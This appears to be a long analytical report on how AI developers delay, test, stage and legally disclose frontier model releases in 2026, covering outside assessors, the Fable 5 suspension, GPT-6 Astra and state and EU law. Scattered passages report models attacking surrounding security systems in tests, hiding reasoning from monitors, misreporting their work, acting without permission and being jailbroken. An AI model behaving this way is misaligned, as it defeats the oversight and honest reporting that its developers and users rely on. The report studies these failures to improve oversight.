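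Critics soon pointed out that this access falls far short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left the company, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already publicly promised.

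OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its caution has some basis, because an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But thezvi's more serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this was the first task in Amodei's proposal. The September incident shows why it matters, because the useful facts were that a run had failed to stop and that staff were unsure what to do. An assessor would be more likely to learn this from messages and conversations than from a model's test results.

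Access alone would not be enough either. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had a total of six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The assessors also only report their findings, and OpenAI decides whether to continue a run. At Vogtle, by contrast, NRC inspectors could intervene during start-up.

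ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the assessments also serve a voluntary accord OpenAI had signed at the White House. Around the same time, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had publicly disclosed far fewer incidents, so it would be useful to know how many of the 80 the assessors will be allowed to examine.

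### Anthropic postpones a run

Anthropic's main delay was to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he did not attribute the delay to any particular incident and would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with safety and security by then. Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

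It is easiest for a developer to be cautious before it starts building a model, when it has no expensive half-trained model to defend. OpenAI's pauses came in response to incidents or worrying test results, and some interrupted work already under way. The contrast with Anthropic does not prove that Anthropic's systems were safer. Amodei had acknowledged less severe incidents of the same kind at his own company. He also said that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Without knowing how serious those issues were, one can't tell whether the number reflects unusual diligence or how much work had been left undone.

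*Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software engineer at Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October gives the delay some support, because it had already mentioned a postponement of more than a month and, as the essay concedes, a false statement there could have legal consequences. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. METR has been assessing the company since October, although thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the developers' arrangements generally fall short of employee-like access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

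### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. He wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the making of the next. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If every generation has to wait before it can contribute, there is a ceiling on the number of generations a year, even if training itself took no time:

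generations per year ≤ 365 ÷ days of waiting

With 14 days the ceiling is 26 a year, far above any present rate, and with 60 to 90 days it is between four and six. Anthropic's own rule is therefore best seen as a trial, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

The cost depends on how much better the new model is. Researchers can keep using the old one while they wait, so they lose only the difference:

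days of progress lost = days of waiting × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Here the speed-up is the pace of research with the new model divided by the pace with the old. If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back a little over two days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If it doubles the pace, the waits set research back 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore causes more delay when models improve suddenly than when they improve gradually. Sudden improvement is also when one would most want people to stop and examine the model, and when a company would be most tempted to break the rule, especially if its rivals weren't waiting.

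Fourteen days is short for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's survey of past test periods, cites the European Union's code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. That is twice the number of business days in two weeks. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them on active evaluation. An outside assessor could hardly finish comparable work within Anthropic's 14-day wait, but could within 60 days.

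A commentator in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that developers should keep pushing ahead in the laboratory and slow down only the release, as drug companies do. The comparison is weak for models that act with tools, because they can break into another company's systems or help design their successors before release, which an experimental drug can't do. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* takes nearly the opposite view, that delaying public release is a mistake unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. One reason to agree is that if only the release is delayed, the company keeps benefiting from a model that outsiders can't study or prepare for, and the gap between what it has and what the public knows about widens.

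Amodei's wait does not cover all internal use, and it would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because the July agents were taking a test and the September agent was still in training. Safety researchers may run the new model with tools from the first day, and it can misbehave for them too. Several details are also unsettled. Unless the rule covers checkpoints, a developer could use a late checkpoint for research before the final model exists. It could also present a large improvement as a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. Better methods for training a model to be honest may also make it more capable, so the line between safety research and capability research is often a matter of opinion, and Anthropic currently decides where to draw it.

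A fixed wait can also end without anyone learning anything, just as a slower filling at Teton would have done little good if nobody had read the instruments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes another kind of checkpoint, which Amodei suggested in his September essay. A model that reached a given level of capability could not advance until its developer had shown specific safety properties. The two ideas would work better together, because the model would advance only if the evidence supported it, and the wait would guarantee a minimum time to examine that evidence. To enforce either, an evaluator would need to see what employees used the new model for during the wait, which requires access to more of the company's internal records than OpenAI has so far agreed to show its assessors.

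## AI models released in stages: from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

After a developer has trained a model and had its own staff try it, it has to decide how to let other people use it. In 2019 OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing far more dangerous models, usually to selected organisations first and then to the public. They could widen access in more ways than OpenAI had in 2019, and could revoke most of the access they had given.

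### GPT-2

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI made it in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abusive posts. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to study each size before publishing the next. It also wanted to give researchers and the public time to prepare.

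Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February, but no sign that those involved had the skill or resources to do much. Solaiman and colleagues report "minimal evidence of misuse". They admit that this method can easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who don't plan their work in public, so the evidence is mainly about amateurs.

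OpenAI also let four research organisations study the model. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. When the researchers picked the best outputs by hand, people found those of the 355-million version credible about 66 percent of the time and those of the two larger versions around 75 percent, about the same as the real articles. A second study without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that the last step, publishing the largest version, would add fairly little to what was already available.

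OpenAI's own detector could tell the largest model's text from human text with about 95 percent accuracy in a test where half the samples were human. Where machine-written text is rare, more of the detector's flags would be wrong. If one article in 100 comes from the model and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind, it will flag about six articles in 100, of which only about one will be the model's.

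Some researchers thought OpenAI was too cautious. The team that built GROVER, a similar model, argued that releasing large text generators helps defenders, because a generator can be good at recognising its own output. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but said it also enables misuse. Students reproduced GPT-2 independently. One in Munich decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI accepted that secrecy could no longer work, since it had already described the model and published the smaller sizes. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi judges that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but that the worry was reasonable at the time.

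OpenAI could not undo any step of the release, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, strip out any safeguards and run the model on their own computers. If OpenAI had discovered serious misuse in September 2019, it could have held back the largest version but not recalled the other three. A leak can also end a planned stage early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened.

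OpenAI chose its own research partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access, since testers who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. In 2026 the developers still chose most of their early users.

### What a developer can widen, and take back

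OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their most advanced models on computers they control or rent, and users send requests to those computers. This lets each company expand several aspects of a release separately.

| What the developer widens | How it can reverse the step | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Users, from staff to vetted organisations to the public | Close accounts or switch the model off | What users have already learned or made |
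| Permitted uses, such as finding software flaws or writing attacks on them | Change the rules and block the requests | Attack code that users already have |
| Tools, such as web search, email or running code | Disconnect the tool | Messages sent and files deleted |
| Autonomy, meaning how long the model works before a person must approve | Require approval more often | Actions the model has already taken |
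| Relaxed safeguards for trusted users | Tighten them again | Answers that got through |
| Access to the weights | No reliable way | Any copy that someone else holds |

Reversing any of the first five steps limits further harm, but only if the developer notices the problem. Reversal also gets harder as customers come to depend on the model, just as grounding a type of airliner gets harder once airlines have hundreds of them.

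### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In early 2026 Anthropic trained a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic writes in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that early signs of unusual ability led it, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. Wide use by staff began on 24 February. In later tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public.

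Instead, in April it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

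Anthropic claimed beforehand that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. It put the risk from misalignment at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also judged that the model could not yet speed up AI research dramatically, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic restricted the model because of concerns about hacking, not because of either judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Doing so anyway speaks well of the company's caution, but the rules therefore didn't specify what evidence would justify lifting the restriction.

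The restricted stage produced a great deal of evidence about the model's usefulness. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. The model found them faster than people could verify, disclose and repair them. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop".

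A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with stronger safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would not answer certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, and that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer them instead. This probably explains most of the apparent contradiction. Anthropic had not found a way to let the public use the model's hacking skills safely, so it tried to block them, and it knowingly set the filters to stop many harmless requests too.

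The release depended much more on these filters and on tests of them than on the partners' findings. The partners had received Mythos Preview to do security work, so they were not testing filters meant to block that work. Their main finding, that repairs were falling behind, was if anything a reason to wait. Anthropic had not committed to a date, but it had a rough deadline in mind because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

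Before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic claimed only that the safeguards were much better than those of any earlier model, and warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

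### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

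The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was one of the original Glasswing partners. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer could release a new model under that standard.

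Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders can repeat the experiment on many of the models it named. The finding also did not contradict Anthropic's pre-launch claim. Two battery failures were enough to discredit a numerical estimate at Boeing, but Anthropic had given no expected rate of jailbreaks, so it is hard to say what would have discredited its claim.

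To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

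A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts is less protective if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does passes one half after 69 attempts. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are too vague to help an attacker. A developer still has to spot repeated attempts and close the account, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days.

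The suspension showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, but also that nobody had agreed what should trigger a withdrawal, as with the 787 and the 737 MAX. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would be more useful if someone other than the developers decided which scores require switching a model off.

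By late November 2026 Anthropic was offering a newer pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, on the same plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that let security teams and life scientists apply for the capabilities that Fable blocks. The public may never get these capabilities, so restricted access was no longer just a stage on the way to general release. This seems sensible if few people need them for legitimate work.

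### GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI warned that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, within a day of reaching that conclusion, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

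This kind of evidence is hard to dispute, because one working attack proves that the model can produce one. Showing that a release will be safe is harder, because it requires showing that failures won't happen. OpenAI claimed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and offered evidence on misuse and the model's own behavior.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, by the formula above, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a nearly 60 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and on monitoring suspicious accounts.

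OpenAI based its tests of the model's own conduct on the Hugging Face incident. The tests gave a model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests and on the model not recognising them as tests. By the 3/n rule for driverless cars, 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. As a second layer of protection, OpenAI planned monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious work, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model can hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

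OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Their version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but would refuse to write attacks. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work to a small group of testers first, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

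OpenAI widened access for ordinary users on a schedule it announced on the first day. A few days with selected customers can reveal crude jailbreaks or filters that block too much, but not rare or carefully hidden misuse. The case for general release therefore had to rest almost entirely on tests done beforehand, for which OpenAI had delayed parts of the project by several weeks. It set no date for expanding access for advanced security work, which gave it more time to learn from the first testers, but it didn't commit to what they would have to find before it expanded access.

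Outside pressure can also change the conditions for release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Governments, by contrast, can press companies to restrict a release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners during the dispute over Fable 5.

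### A finished model that stayed inside

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI dropped plans to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest than Astra with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

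OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because it was better at staying within what users had authorised. The next version, a close relative, was worse at this. Comparing a new model with its predecessor on the same tests is a practical way to catch such a decline. This method relies on the predecessor having been safe enough, and a developer that tolerates a small decline each time could end up with a much worse model without ever failing the comparison.

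OpenAI built this model and then did not release it, which is a counterexample to the fear that a finished product always gets approved. But OpenAI gave up less than Shoreham's owners did, because it hoped to keep the pretrained base model and put it through new reinforcement learning. Sam Altman also described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is both risky and a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to release it. Mythos Preview is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic withheld it from the public for being too good at something.

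### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI researchers' method for estimating how a model will behave after release. The researchers start with real conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use. After release, they grade real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

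They tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which are made up of past prompts that had provoked bad replies, cover only forbidden content. For that content, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the usual tests 54 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also gives the 92 and 54 percent figures.

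The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was better for most of the rates that changed substantially. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated computing environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

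The method's greatest strength is that the model has few signs that it is being tested. When the researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of standard tests as tests. It gave the same label to about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. With a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the simulation correctly identified the better-behaved of two models about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

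A developer could use such forecasts to decide whether to widen access. It could publish the expected rate for each kind of misbehaviour, open the model to a small group, and stop if the real rate was, say, five times higher than forecast. The crew at Vogtle 3 similarly compared measurements with predictions at each power level. GPT-5.4 would have failed this rule because of calculator hacking, a fairly minor fault, so the developer would need stricter limits for dangerous behaviour than for annoying behaviour.

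For the worst harms, though, a simulation is unlikely to produce any cases to count. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of a million is:

1 − e^(−1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 9.5 percent

The simulation also cannot show how a model will use tools that the older model didn't have. When a model acts on outside systems, another model has to simulate those systems' responses, because running an untested model on the real systems could cause the harm the researchers want to predict. In a trial with OpenAI employees' coding sessions, the simulated responses became realistic enough that a third model could hardly distinguish them from the real ones.

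The simulation normally produces only one reply, so it misses users who lead a model towards a forbidden answer over many messages. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's research, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating more turns in early experiments, but they were estimating misbehaviour in ordinary use, where few people try to trick the model.

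Old conversations also come from people using a weaker model. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers has little reason to ask a model that can't help, and may not try until a more capable one is released. The developer of a model like Astra has to learn about these users before release from people paid to imitate them, or after release from the users themselves.

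## What AI law requires before release

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided which tests had to come before each 2026 release, but they had some legal duties. By December, California and the European Union (EU) required large developers to publish or file documents about a new frontier model, normally by release day. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. None of these laws required a regulator's approval before release. The EU's rules for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices, come closer to requiring approval, but many makers will assess their own systems, and the duties don't begin until December 2027.

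| Rule | What the developer owes before release | Can a regulator stop the release? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published policy and a published report on each model | No, only penalties afterwards | Yes, through confidential summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus registration | No, only penalties afterwards | Yes, through confidential summaries |
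| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | No, only penalties afterwards | Yes, through confidential summaries |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report filed with the EU's AI Office | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Partly |
| EU, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment, by the maker or an outside body | Yes, where an outside body must certify; otherwise afterwards | Yes, if the maker puts the system to its intended use |
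| White House accord | Voluntary promises | No | No legal duty |

### California: a policy and a report

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Performing that many would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second. A company has to plan for computing on this scale, so it will usually know before training starts whether the law will apply.

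*SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it must describe how it sets them and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

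The company must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" release. The report summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Since the report can come out at the same time as the model, the company can release the model before anyone outside has read the report. By contrast, NRC staff read every closure notice at Vogtle before the plant's operator could load fuel.

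A company that breaks its own policy can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but the company can rewrite the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

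Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident that causes neither injury nor a billion-dollar loss counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September hurt nobody, so a company could plausibly decide that it need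 not report a similar incident. SB 53 therefore lets AI developers leave many near misses unreported, although California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways because of near misses.

### New York: registration before development

New York's legislature initially passed a stricter law. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes its ban on releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The developer would still have judged the risk first, but an unsafe release would have been illegal in itself.

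New York's governor negotiated an amendment that replaced the RAISE Act's text with one close to California's. She signed it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the same kind of policy and report. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Internal-use summaries are due every three months unless a new office in the state's financial regulator agrees to another schedule.

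Under the bill, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence in that it covers development and so applies even before training, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The AEC, by contrast, had to make at least a provisional finding about safety before PRDC could build Fermi 1.

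### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers report. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Requirements for registration, model reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and 72-hour incident reports take effect on 1 January 2027. Requirements for a published policy and a yearly outside audit follow on 1 January 2028. Penalties match New York's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move beyond relying on developers' own documents.

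The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

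The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own policy, so a company could pass by following a weak policy. Morrison Foerster's term for these audits, "safety audits of frontier AI models", therefore overstates them a bit. The audits are still useful because they check whether a company follows its own safety practices, which critics complained that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors was doing.

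The yearly audit doesn't have to come before a release. If a company releases a model at a random point between audits, the next audit begins six months later on average. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a company could release and replace a model before the next audit began.

California considered the same requirement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the audits from the final law.

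### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but this doesn't make the companies' promises legal duties.

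The accord might matter in court indirectly. SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer falsely claimed to have the accord's safeguards, California might be able to seek a penalty.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December. The federal government relied on export controls when it forced the frontier model Fable 5 out of use in June, three days after the model's public release.

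A federal law could also weaken the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Illinois's audit requirement would then presumably survive a federal law that didn't require audits, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration had so far tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Democrats will control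 both houses of Congress from January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models. The firm doubts that anyone can predict the rules' scope or timing under a divided government.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and another for high-risk systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The notice may be due before the model is finished, but the developer can continue without waiting for a reply.

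Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. A company that declines to sign the code has to satisfy the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in another way.

A signatory must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if it is acting in good faith and immediately sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office can therefore see more of the reasoning than California's public can, but not necessarily sooner.

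The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a very large company, that is a much greater threat than an American state's penalty of a few million dollars.

The Act mostly exempts research and testing before release. It can treat a model used internally as if it were on the market, but only when that use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks during development as well, but the full report is due only at release, so a developer that never releases a model may never have to write one.

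### How OpenAI turns these duties into steps

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both the Californian and European requirements for a written policy (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines a risk as severe if an incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in the company's Preparedness Framework.

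OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for hacking, weapons and loss of control. Before release, staff run tests and compare the scores with levels they chose beforehand. Some results can rule out a higher tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached one, so staff may look for more evidence from human experts and outside evaluators. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

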